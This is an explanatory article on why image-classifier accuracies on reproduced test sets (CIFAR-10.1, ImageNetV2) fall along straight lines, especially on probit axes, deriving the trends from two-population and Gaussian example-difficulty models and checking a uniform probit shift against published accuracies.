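# Example-difficulty models and the linear accuracy trends they explain on probit axes

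## Reproduced test sets and the trend they revealed

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Researchers build one by fitting a model, usually a neural network, to a training set of labelled pictures. They then measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on a test set of labelled pictures that were not used in the fitting. The two sets are kept separate because large networks can memorise their training pictures. Deep networks trained on the CIFAR-10 benchmark usually label all their training pictures correctly, so training accuracy is a poor guide to how they will do on new ones. Nobody can directly observe a model's accuracy over the whole population of pictures from which the test set came, so researchers use test accuracy to estimate it.

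The estimate is sound only if the model does not depend on the test set, and common practice breaks this condition. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt writes that statistics advises locking test sets in a vault, while machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone. Researchers try many settings and publish whichever scores best on the test set, and other groups start from the published settings. Each round of selection can favour models that happen to suit those particular test pictures, and the resulting inflation of scores is called overfitting to the test set.

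By 2018, researchers had competed in this way on two benchmarks for almost a decade. CIFAR-10, published in 2009, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its organisers never released the labels of the official test set, so most papers use its 50,000 validation images as the test set. To check how far the published scores could be trusted, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 by repeating its creators' steps. A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet and enlarged the CIFAR-10 study.

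### Building CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

CIFAR-10 draws its images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under about 75,000 keywords. It did not exhaust any of the keywords it used, so Recht and colleagues could match the old test set closely. They traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and listed the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together cover more than 95 percent of the dataset. Matching keywords mattered because the most common one for airplanes is "stealth bomber", and a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One researcher then followed the original instructions for student labellers to pick about 9,000 candidates, and a second removed unclear images. From the rest, they sampled about 2,000 in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates of any CIFAR-10 image to produce CIFAR-10.1. They kept it small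 partly to avoid using up any keyword's images, since the last remaining ones might be harder.

ImageNetV2 took more steps to build. Recht and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, the source of almost all the original validation images, and gathered 208,145 candidates. Most had been uploaded in the year after ImageNet's collection ended. They sorted results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ordering may rely on models trained on ImageNet. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency.

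The grids also contained original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for the old set and the new candidates under the same conditions. For each class, they drew ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the distribution in the original set, and they reviewed all 10,000 by hand. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the originals. They also drew two easier versions using stricter selection, but "ImageNetV2" usually refers to the matched version. In both projects, they ran no classifier on the new images until the set was final.

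A shifted test set is a second test set drawn from a somewhat different distribution than the original. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are shifted test sets, although their makers intended to match the original distributions.

### Lower accuracies in nearly the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on both CIFAR-10 test sets and 67 on both ImageNet test sets. Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The researchers summarise the ImageNet drops as 11 to 14 points, but their full results show drops of 10.3 to 13.6 points for convolutional networks, the kind of neural network that then dominated image recognition. On a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses is right, the best ImageNet model fell from 96 to 90 percent, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

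The order of the models hardly changed. No model moved more than four places among the 34 on CIFAR-10, or more than five among the 67 on ImageNet. A straight line fitted through the pairs of accuracies, here called the trend line, describes both datasets well. In percentages, the fits are:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

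The 95 percent confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. In the 2018 study of 30 models, the line for CIFAR-10 was similar, with a slope of 1.62 and an offset of −65.5.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Trend line's value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10: Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 91.4 |
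| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (weakest) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 68.1 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet-large (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 42.5 |

The random-features model in the table predates deep learning and has little in common with the networks above it, yet it falls almost exactly on the line. On ImageNet, the study also included three Fisher vector models, an older type, with accuracies of 21 to 35 percent on the original test set. These lost 6 to 11 points, less than most of the networks, so the ImageNet formula should not be applied to accuracies that low.

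Hardt concludes from results like these that model rankings replicate from one dataset to another, but accuracies do not. He cites a more extreme case, ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to resemble ImageNet only in size. The main ImageNet-era designs, when retrained on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

### Three possible sources of the drop

To sort out the causes, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the population of pictures behind it, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its population. Writing A for a model's accuracy (they use error rates, which reverses every sign), the drop is

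A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on the original test set has inflated the score. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of drawing pictures from a slightly different population. The third is the generalization gap, which here is only sampling error, because no model was trained or tuned on the new images. It is the easiest to rule out as an explanation for the drops in accuracy. With 10,000 images, chance moves an accuracy by at most about 1 point at 95 percent confidence and 2 points at 99.99 percent, far less than the drops on ImageNet. With the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1, the margin is 1 to 2 points, which is also too small to explain the drops there.

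The adaptivity gap can't be distinguished from the distribution gap for a single model, but a series of models makes it possible to compare them. Later, better models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so they should have larger adaptivity gaps. If much of their apparent progress were overfitting, a one-point gain on the original test set would bring a gain of less than one point on the new one, and the trend line would have a slope below 1, or even be flat in the extreme case. Instead, accuracy rises more on the new test set. Between ResNet-110 and the later Shake-Shake network, it rises by 3.6 points on the original CIFAR-10 test set and by 7.8 points on CIFAR-10.1.

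This is good evidence against severe overfitting, but milder overfitting remains possible. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope. A change in the images can also push the slope above 1 by itself, for instance when strong models have little accuracy left to lose, and this could make a modest amount of overfitting hard to detect.

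The slope for ImageNet is now in question because *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in how selection frequencies were matched. With only ten annotators per image, the measured frequency is noisy, and an image that most people find doubtful will sometimes score high by chance. The Flickr pool held more doubtful images than ImageNet, whose images had already passed a similar filter. So when a Flickr image and an ImageNet image had the same measured frequency, the Flickr image probably had the lower true frequency. With 40 new annotators per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, although the first measurement had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead.

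After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues attribute all but 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop to the difference in selection frequency. The slope falls from 1.13 (on their set of models) to 1.01 ± 0.09. ImageNet therefore no longer offers positive evidence against overfitting, but it offers little evidence for it either, since even a slope of 0.92, the low end of that range, would mean that 92 percent of each gain carried over. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, whose creators did not match on selection frequency.

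Other evidence suggests that reusing test sets does less damage than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) mentions a rebuilt test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which its makers saw no overfitting. The paper's explanation for the limited damage is that models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions. A thousand such models offer far fewer chances of a lucky fit than a thousand independent ones.

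Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation directly. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that govern how a model trains. In each run they trained a model under 30 random settings and compared the setting that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. On CIFAR-10 the two choices gave the same test accuracy in 48 percent of runs, nearly always because they were the same setting. The average inflation was roughly half the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the designs barely changed. Thirty trials are far fewer than a field runs in ten years of public competition, so the experiment gives a better bound on the harm from one project's tuning than on the harm from a whole field's.

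That leaves the distribution gap as the most likely cause, though it was hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1 percent of the time, barely above chance. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised one standard network's accuracy on the other half from 84.9 to at most 85.4 percent. Retuning its hyperparameters gained half a point. About 8 percent of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, which networks almost always classify correctly, but this explains at most 1 point of the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images are slightly harder for models because of small differences in how people selected them, although a small trial with human labellers found no difference in difficulty for people.

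### Probits and logits

A line through raw accuracies cannot hold over the full range. The CIFAR-10 line reaches zero at an original accuracy of 43 percent, but a model guessing at random among the ten classes should still get about 10 percent right. Statisticians often transform quantities between 0 and 1 to an unbounded scale before analyzing them, and work on trend lines commonly uses two such transforms.

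The probit starts from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its cumulative distribution function, written Φ(z), is the probability that a random draw from the bell curve falls below z:

Φ(z) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−t²/2) dt, with t running from −∞ to z.

Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The probit is the inverse function, Φ⁻¹. It converts an accuracy p to the point on the horizontal axis that has a share p of the area under the bell curve to its left. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of accuracy divided by error, ln(p / (1 − p)).

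| Accuracy (%) | Probit | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.67 | −1.10 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 85 | 1.04 | 1.73 |
| 93 | 1.48 | 2.59 |
| 98 | 2.05 | 3.89 |

The logit and probit transforms are both nearly linear in the middle of the range and stretch the ends. The step from 93 to 98 percent is 0.58 on the probit scale, more than four times the step from 50 to 55 percent. This matches the common intuition that the step from 93 to 98 percent is the larger improvement, since it eliminates five of every seven remaining errors. Once rescaled, the logit has much the same shape as the probit, but it stretches the extremes somewhat more.

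On probit axes the trend line takes the form

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v,

where u is the slope and v the offset. Recht and colleagues found that this form fits their ImageNet results better than a line in raw accuracy does, and that a single line then covers all 67 models, Fisher vectors included, from 21 to 83 percent.

The six CIFAR-10 networks with original accuracies between 93.0 and 93.6 percent all lost between 6.9 and 8.8 points, although they came from two different families of designs. The definition of accuracy does not require such similar drops. Two models that each score 93 percent could fail on different images, and a change in the mix of images could then lower one model's accuracy by 3 points and the other's by 15. Yet a model's original accuracy is nearly enough to predict its new accuracy, whatever the model and however it reached that score. It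 is not obvious why one number should be enough when the drops vary so much across the table, or why the relation should be straighter on a scale derived from the normal distribution, which has no evident connection to the images.

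## How a difficulty scale produces a straight line

A single number per model can determine its accuracy on two test sets if that number determines how well the model does on each kind of image, and the test sets differ only in how much of each kind they contain. Recht and colleagues developed this idea in 2018 by dividing images into easy and hard, and again in 2019 by placing every image on a continuous scale of difficulty.

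### Easy and hard images

In the 2018 paper on CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues suppose that the original test set contains two groups of images, one easy and one hard. If a model's error rate on the easy images is e, its error rate on the hard images is κe, where κ is greater than 1 and the same for every model. Because all models share the same κ, a model's error rate on the easy images determines its error rate on the hard ones.

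Write p for the share of hard images in the original test set and q for their share in the new one. The model's overall error rates are

original error = (1 − p)·e + p·κe = (1 − p + pκ)·e

new error = (1 − q)·e + q·κe = (1 − q + qκ)·e.

Dividing the new error by the original error cancels e and leaves the ratio

R = (1 − q + qκ) / (1 − p + pκ).

R depends on the images but not on the model, so the change of test set multiplies every model's error rate by the same factor. Since accuracy is 1 minus error, the accuracies satisfy

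new accuracy = R · original accuracy + (1 − R).

This is a straight line on raw axes, with no probits involved. (Recht and colleagues leave the constant 1 − R out of the last line of their derivation, but the lines above it imply it.)

Suppose κ is 5 and the share of hard images rises from 25 to 75 percent. R is then 4/2 = 2. A model that misses 4 percent of the easy images and 20 percent of the hard ones goes from 8 percent error to 16. A model that makes half as many mistakes in each group goes from 4 percent to 8. The weaker model loses 8 points and the stronger one loses 4, and the line through them has a slope of 2. It meets the diagonal at 100 percent, where a perfect model would lose nothing. With ten groups instead of two, each with its own multiple of e, the ratio of new to original error would still be the same for every model.

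The two-population model explains why classifiers keep their order and why better ones lose fewer points, but the error ratio isn't constant, as the model assumes. For the 30 CIFAR-10 classifiers in the 2018 study, the ratio ranges from 1.7 to 3.1 and rises as accuracy improves. It is 1.7 to 2.0 for classifiers with an original error above 11 percent, 2.0 to 2.4 for those between 5 and 7.5 percent, and 2.4 to 3.1 for those below 5 percent. The fitted line also gives only 96.5 percent accuracy on the new images at 100 percent original accuracy. With κ = 5, the formula gives an impossible error rate, above 100 percent, for any classifier that misses more than a fifth of the easy images. Recht and colleagues offered the mixture only as an illustration and noted that the real test sets have a more complex composition.

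### The Gaussian difficulty model

In their 2019 ImageNetV2 paper, Recht and colleagues replaced the two groups with a continuous scale. Every image has a difficulty τ (tau), which can be any real number, and every model has a skill s on the same scale. In the acknowledgements, Recht and colleagues credit Moritz Hardt with a precursor to this difficulty model.

The explanation rests on two assumptions. First, image difficulty within a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, called the difficulty spread. Second, a model of skill s correctly classifies an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the inverse of the probit function.

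A model therefore has a 50 percent chance of getting an image right when the image's difficulty equals the model's skill. The chance is 84 percent if the image is one unit easier, 98 percent if it is two units easier, and 16 percent if it is one unit harder. These probabilities describe the share of images at a given difficulty that the model gets right, rather than repeated attempts at one image, because a trained network normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same image.

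The model's accuracy A on the whole test set is the average of that probability over all the difficulties in the set:

A = E[Φ(s − τ)], with τ normal, mean μ, standard deviation σ.

As it stands, this is an integral of one bell-curve formula against another. Rewriting Φ as a probability makes it easy to solve. Let ε be a random draw from the standard normal distribution, independent of τ. By definition, Φ(x) is the probability that ε falls below x, so

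Φ(s − τ) = P(ε < s − τ) = P(τ + ε < s).

The second step only moves τ to the other side of the inequality, but it makes the model more intuitive. A classifier is correct when its skill exceeds the image's difficulty plus some noise. The noise stands for whatever makes an image easier or harder for that classifier than its difficulty would suggest, such as an unusual camera angle that the classifier handles well.

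Averaging over the images now means letting τ vary as well as ε, so that

A = P(τ + ε < s), with both τ and ε random.

The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and both the means and the variances add. The difficulty has mean μ and variance σ², and the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum has mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into a standard normal variable, which gives

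A = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Taking the probit of both sides removes Φ:

Φ⁻¹(A) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

Accuracy on the probit scale is thus a linear function of skill. This linearity comes from the assumption that the difficulties and the noise are normally distributed.

The rest is ordinary algebra. Let the original test set have mean μ₁ and spread σ₁, and let the shifted test set have μ₂ and σ₂. Write z₁ and z₂ for a model's probit-scaled accuracies on them. The same skill s appears in both:

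z₁ = (s − μ₁) / √(σ₁² + 1)

z₂ = (s − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

Solving the equation for z₁ gives s = μ₁ + z₁·√(σ₁² + 1). Substituting this into the equation for z₂ gives

z₂ = u·z₁ + v,

where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

The equation no longer contains the model's skill. Its slope u and offset v depend only on the two test sets, so all models fall on the same line, however they work and whatever their accuracy. The fit is exact apart from the sampling error of finite test sets.

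### What the slope and the offset mean

In a uniform shift, the mean difficulty rises by d and the spread stays the same. The slope is then 1 and the offset is −d / √(σ² + 1). On probit axes, the trend line runs parallel to the diagonal and below it, so every model's accuracy falls by the same number of probits.

A change in the spread of difficulty changes the slope of the line. If the new test set has the same mean difficulty but a wider spread, the slope is below 1 and the offset is zero. The line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50 percent, because a model whose skill equals the mean difficulty scores 50 percent at any spread. Models above that point do worse on the new test set, because the added very easy images raise their accuracy only a little and the added very hard ones lower it a lot. A model with a skill one unit above the mean difficulty scores 84 percent when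 all images are equally difficult, but only 69 percent when the spread is 1.73. Models below 50 percent do better, because the new set has more images easy enough for them to classify correctly. A narrower spread has the opposite effects and gives a slope above 1.

The offset is the probit-scaled accuracy on the new test set of a model that scored exactly 50 percent on the original. It depends on both the rise in difficulty and the spread of difficulty in the new test set. A given rise lowers this accuracy less when the spread is wide, because a smaller share of the images lies near the difficulty where the model starts to fail.

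When both the mean and the spread change, the line is no longer parallel to the diagonal and crosses it at z₁ = v / (1 − u). For example, with a slope of 1.2 and an offset of −0.5, they cross at 2.5 probits, or 99.4 percent accuracy. Models below that accuracy do worse on the new test set, and models above it do better. A test set with a higher mean difficulty is therefore harder for every model only if the slope is exactly 1. The order of the models never changes, because the slope is a ratio of two positive numbers and so is always positive.

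An invented example shows these effects. Three models, A, B and C, have skills of 0.5, 1.25 and 2. The original test set has a mean difficulty of 0 and a spread of 0.75, which makes √(σ² + 1) equal to 1.25. The first new test set raises the mean to 0.5, the second widens the spread to 1.33, and the third does both. Each table cell gives the probit and, in brackets, the accuracy.

| Model | Original | Uniform shift | Wider spread | Both changes |
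|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 (65.5%) | 0.00 (50.0%) | 0.30 (61.8%) | 0.00 (50.0%) |
| B | 1.00 (84.1%) | 0.60 (72.6%) | 0.75 (77.3%) | 0.45 (67.4%) |
| C | 1.60 (94.5%) | 1.20 (88.5%) | 1.20 (88.5%) | 0.90 (81.6%) |
| Slope | | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Offset | | −0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |

Under the uniform shift, each model loses 0.4 probits, but the accuracy losses are about 16, 12 and 6 points. On raw axes, the three points lie on a curve that steepens as accuracy rises. Each extra point of original accuracy adds about 1.2 points on the new test set between A and B, and about 1.5 between B and C. A slope above 1 on raw axes can therefore occur when all images are harder by the same amount. The ratio of new to original error also rises, from about 1.5 for A to 2.1 for C. The CIFAR-10 models show the same tendency, which the two-population model cannot reproduce.

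Model C scores 88.5 percent after either the uniform shift or the widening, so its drop alone cannot show which occurred. Also including model A distinguishes the two, because its accuracy falls to 50 percent after the uniform shift but only to 61.8 percent after the widening.

### What the accuracies leave open

Even a perfect trend line through thousands of models determines only u and v, not the mean difficulties or the spreads. The table below lists four versions of the uniform shift from the example. They assume very different spreads, skills and rises in difficulty, but give exactly the same accuracies for A, B and C on both test sets.

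| Spread (σ) | √(σ² + 1) | Skills of A, B and C | Rise in mean difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5, 1.25, 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.73 | 2 | 0.8, 2.0, 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.04, 2.6, 4.16 | 1.04 |

Accuracies on two test sets are not enough to determine every quantity in the difficulty model. With n models there are n + 4 unknowns, which are the n skills and the mean and spread of difficulty for each test set. The data provide only n + 2 facts, which are the n original accuracies and, because the points lie on a line, its slope and offset. One of the two remaining unknowns is the zero point of the scale, which is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and kelvin, because adding 10 to every skill and every difficulty changes no accuracy. The other is the size of the difficulty spread relative to the noise, a real property of the images that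 the accuracies leave unknown. A third test set would not determine it, because it would add two unknowns, a mean and a spread, and only two facts, a slope and an offset.

The accuracies determine the rise in difficulty divided by √(σ² + 1), which is the offset in probits, but not the rise itself. A statement such as "the new images are half a unit harder" therefore has no fixed meaning unless the spread σ is known from another source.

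The slope can rule out some spreads. Because √(σ² + 1) is at least 1 on either test set, a slope of 0.75 means that it is at least 1/0.75, or 1.33, on the new test set, so the new spread is at least 0.88. A slope above 1 puts a similar lower limit on the original spread. A slope of exactly 1 requires only that the two spreads be equal, whatever their size.

### Independent errors and perfect order

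The missing information is in which images each model gets right. Two models with the same accuracy can fail on the same images or on different ones, and the amount of overlap depends on the spread. Calculating the overlap under the Gaussian difficulty model requires assuming that the noise is independent between models, an assumption the accuracy formula did not need.

At one extreme, σ = 0 and all images are equally difficult. Each model then has the same chance of success on every image, and the models' errors are independent. If one model scores 60 percent and another 80 percent, the weaker one is right and the stronger one wrong on 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 percent of the images. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, call this share the dominance probability.

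At the other extreme, σ is so large that the noise hardly matters. A model is right on nearly every image whose difficulty lies below its skill and wrong on nearly every image above it. A better model is then right wherever a worse one is, and the dominance probability is zero. Mania and Sra describe such a set of models as ordered. (The skills have to spread out along with the difficulties in this limit, or every accuracy would drift towards 50 percent.)

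The cases in between follow from the noise form of the model. One classifier is right when τ + ε < s, and another is right when τ + ε′ < s′, with the same τ but different noise. The two sums share the variance σ² out of a total of σ² + 1, so their correlation is ρ = σ² / (σ² + 1). For two models that both score 50 percent, the chance that a particular one is right where the other is wrong has a simple formula:

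1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

It gives 25 percent when σ is 0, 16.7 percent when σ is 1, and 7.2 percent when σ is 3, and it approaches zero as σ grows. Both accuracies stay at 50 percent, so a plot of accuracies would not show the change.

Real ImageNet models lie between the extremes. Mania and Sra computed the dominance probability for every pair among 66 models from the ImageNetV2 study. All were below 9 percent, and 76 percent were below 5 percent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors were independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8 percent of the images. If 66 models each had the group's average accuracy of 75.6 percent and erred independently, they would all be right on fewer than one image in ten million.

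The results do not fit a perfect order of difficulty shared by all models either. The best ImageNet model missed about 17 percent of the original test images, and under a perfect order every other model would have missed those too. Only 4.7 percent of the images were missed by every model. Difficulty evidently varies a good deal from image to image, but models still differ in which images they misclassify.

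### Why a shared scale is not enough

A shared difficulty scale does not by itself produce a straight line. Mania and Sra give an example of three ordered models that score 60, 70 and 80 percent on the original test set and 50, 90 and 90 percent on a new one. A single scale fits these scores. In the original test set, 10 percent of the images have difficulties between the skill levels of the weakest and middle models, and another 10 percent have difficulties between those of the middle and best models. In the new test set, these shares are 40 percent and zero. The models remain ordered on both sets, but the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two.

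A shared scale with perfect order guarantees only that a model that does better than another on one test set won't do worse than it on the other. A straight line also requires a limit on how the distribution of difficulty can change. The Gaussian difficulty model assumes that difficulty is normally distributed in both test sets, so switching test sets can change the mean and spread of difficulty but can't pile up images at one point on the scale.

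Mania and Sra use a looser restriction. For any three models, they limit how much the frequency of each pattern of right and wrong answers can change between the test sets, leaving out images that all three get right or all three get wrong. They estimated those limits from ImageNet and ImageNetV2. For ordered models with original accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent, the limits keep the middle model within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. The guarantee is much weaker without the ordering. When the three models erred independently on the original test set, they found a new distribution within the same limits that put the middle model 16.3 points off the line.

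The Gaussian difficulty model rules out that last case even when σ is 0, because changing the test set can alter the difficulties but not the noise. In the counterexample, the new distribution favours combinations of images that suit some models and not others. The derivation of the exact line therefore assumes that, for every model, the noise has the same distribution in both test sets and is independent of difficulty. If the new images suited one model's particular strengths, that model would rise above the line without any change in its skill.

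Recht and colleagues warned that their model should not be seen as "the true explanation" and hoped that it would inform experiments on natural variation between test sets. They called the choice of Φ for the chance of a correct answer "somewhat arbitrary", since other S-shaped curves are plausible and the normal one mainly keeps the calculation simple. Mania and Sra's looser conditions, which require no normal distribution, also lead to trends that look nearly straight on probit axes. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) proposes another candidate theory, based on a Gaussian model of the data, that relates the strength of the correlation between accuracies to changes in the data's covariance. The difficulty model predicts a straight line on probit axes, but finding one does not rule out these alternatives.

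## A uniform rise in difficulty, checked against ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1

If ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 are uniformly harder than the original test sets, every model should lose the same number of probits, however accurate it is. The accuracies Recht and colleagues published in 2019 are enough to check this by hand.

### The loss in probits

A model's probit gap, δ, is the probit of its original accuracy minus the probit of its new accuracy. Under a uniform shift, δ is the rise in mean difficulty divided by √(σ² + 1). The table shows the calculation for nine models.

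| Model | Accuracies (%) | Original probit | New probit | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 → 95.5 | 2.144 | 1.695 | 0.45 | ±0.11 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 → 85.2 | 1.514 | 1.045 | 0.47 | ±0.08 |
| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5 → 77.5 | 1.200 | 0.755 | 0.44 | ±0.07 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (weakest) | 83.3 → 67.9 | 0.966 | 0.465 | 0.50 | ±0.06 |
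| ImageNet: PNASNet-large | 82.9 → 72.2 | 0.950 | 0.589 | 0.36 | ±0.03 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 → 67.0 | 0.782 | 0.440 | 0.34 | ±0.03 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 → 44.0 | 0.164 | −0.151 | 0.31 | ±0.03 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, largest | 35.1 → 24.1 | −0.383 | −0.703 | 0.32 | ±0.03 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, smallest | 21.2 → 15.0 | −0.800 | −1.036 | 0.24 | ±0.03 |

The four CIFAR-10 models lose between 2.9 and 15.4 percentage points of accuracy, but their probit gaps differ by at most 0.06. On ImageNet, the gap is between 0.31 and 0.36 for every model except the smallest Fisher vector model.

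The full results look much the same. Across all 34 CIFAR-10 models, the gap averages 0.48 and runs from 0.40 to 0.57. Across the 64 convolutional networks tested on ImageNet, it averages 0.35 and runs from 0.31 to 0.37. The calculations below use these two averages.

The margins in the table cover sampling error on both test sets. A small error e in an accuracy shifts its probit x by roughly e / φ(x), where φ(x) = exp(−x²/2) / √(2π) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. The curve is low in the tails, so an error of 0.1 percentage points shifts the probit by 0.025 at 98.4 percent accuracy but by 0.0025 at 50 percent. The margins are widest for the best CIFAR-10 models because of this effect and because CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images. The CIFAR-10 gaps have a standard deviation of 0.04, about the same as the standard error of a single gap, so sampling error could account for most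 of their scatter.

All the models are tested on the same images, so if the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1 happened to be unusually hard, every gap would rise together. Averaging over 34 models therefore makes δ hardly more certain. Comparisons between models are more precise than these margins suggest, because models share many of their errors, as Mania and Sra stress. For two ImageNet models of similar accuracy, these shared errors cut the standard error of the difference between them by more than a third.

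### Why the raw slopes exceed 1

A constant loss in probits produces a curve on raw axes, and the steepness of that curve follows from the formula for the bell curve. Let x be a model's probit on the original test set. Its raw accuracies are then Φ(x) on the original set and Φ(x − δ) on the new one. A slightly better model, with a probit of x + dx, gains φ(x)·dx on the original set and φ(x − δ)·dx on the new one. The local slope on raw axes is the ratio of the two gains:

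local slope = φ(x − δ) / φ(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2).

The second form follows because the factor √(2π) cancels and the exponents differ by x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2, which equals δx − δ²/2.

The slope exceeds 1 for accurate models because they have little accuracy left to gain on the original images. At 98 percent accuracy, most of those images are far too easy for a little more skill to matter. The new images are harder, so more of them lie near the limit of what the model can do, and the same increase in skill raises accuracy more on them.

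At 93 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, x is 1.476 and the local slope is exp(0.708 − 0.115), or 1.81. The next table gives the slope, the new accuracy, and the ratio of new to original error that a uniform shift implies at other original accuracies.

| Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy, uniform shift (%) | New accuracy, actual (%) | Local slope | Error ratio, uniform shift | Error ratio, actual |
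|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (δ = 0.48): 83.3 | 68.7 | 67.9 | 1.42 | 1.88 | 1.92 |
| 88.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 1.59 | 2.05 | 1.96 |
| 93.5 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 1.84 | 2.32 | 2.28 |
| 98.4 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 2.49 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| ImageNet (δ = 0.35): 35.1 | 23.2 | 24.1 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 56.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 1.24 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| 82.9 | 72.6 | 72.2 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 1.63 |

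A uniform shift in difficulty, with one value δ per dataset, matches accuracy on the new test set to within 1.8 points for every CIFAR-10 model and 1.4 points for every convolutional network on ImageNet. The test of the idea is whether the same δ fits both weak and strong models. Matching the average drop doesn't test it, because δ is estimated from the same accuracies.

A straight line fitted to a curve has a slope somewhere between the curve's steepest and shallowest parts. If each CIFAR-10 model's new accuracy is replaced with Φ(x − 0.48), a least-squares line through the results has a slope of 1.75, compared with the published 1.69. The same calculation for the 64 ImageNet networks gives about 1.15, compared with the published 1.11. Both results fall within the published confidence intervals, so a uniform shift accounts for both slopes, even though one is much steeper.

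Most of the difference between the two slopes comes from the models' original accuracy. With the smaller ImageNet gap of 0.35, CIFAR-10.1 would still have a slope of 1.58 at 93 percent, while ImageNetV2 would have a slope of only 1.25 at 76 percent even with the larger CIFAR-10.1 gap of 0.48. The CIFAR-10 models are further into the tail of the bell curve, where new accuracy rises steeply with original accuracy.

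A smaller uniform shift should produce a slope closer to 1. For a model at 76 percent, the 3.6-point drop that remained after Engstrom and colleagues' correction is a probit gap of 0.11. That gap implies a local slope of 1.07, which is within the margin of their corrected slope.

### Where the drop is largest

The drop in raw accuracy is Φ(x) − Φ(x − δ). It grows with original accuracy until the local slope reaches 1, then shrinks. The slope is 1 when δx − δ²/2 = 0, which gives x = δ/2. The model that loses the most accuracy therefore has an original accuracy of Φ(δ/2) and a new accuracy of 1 − Φ(δ/2), equally far above and below 50 percent.

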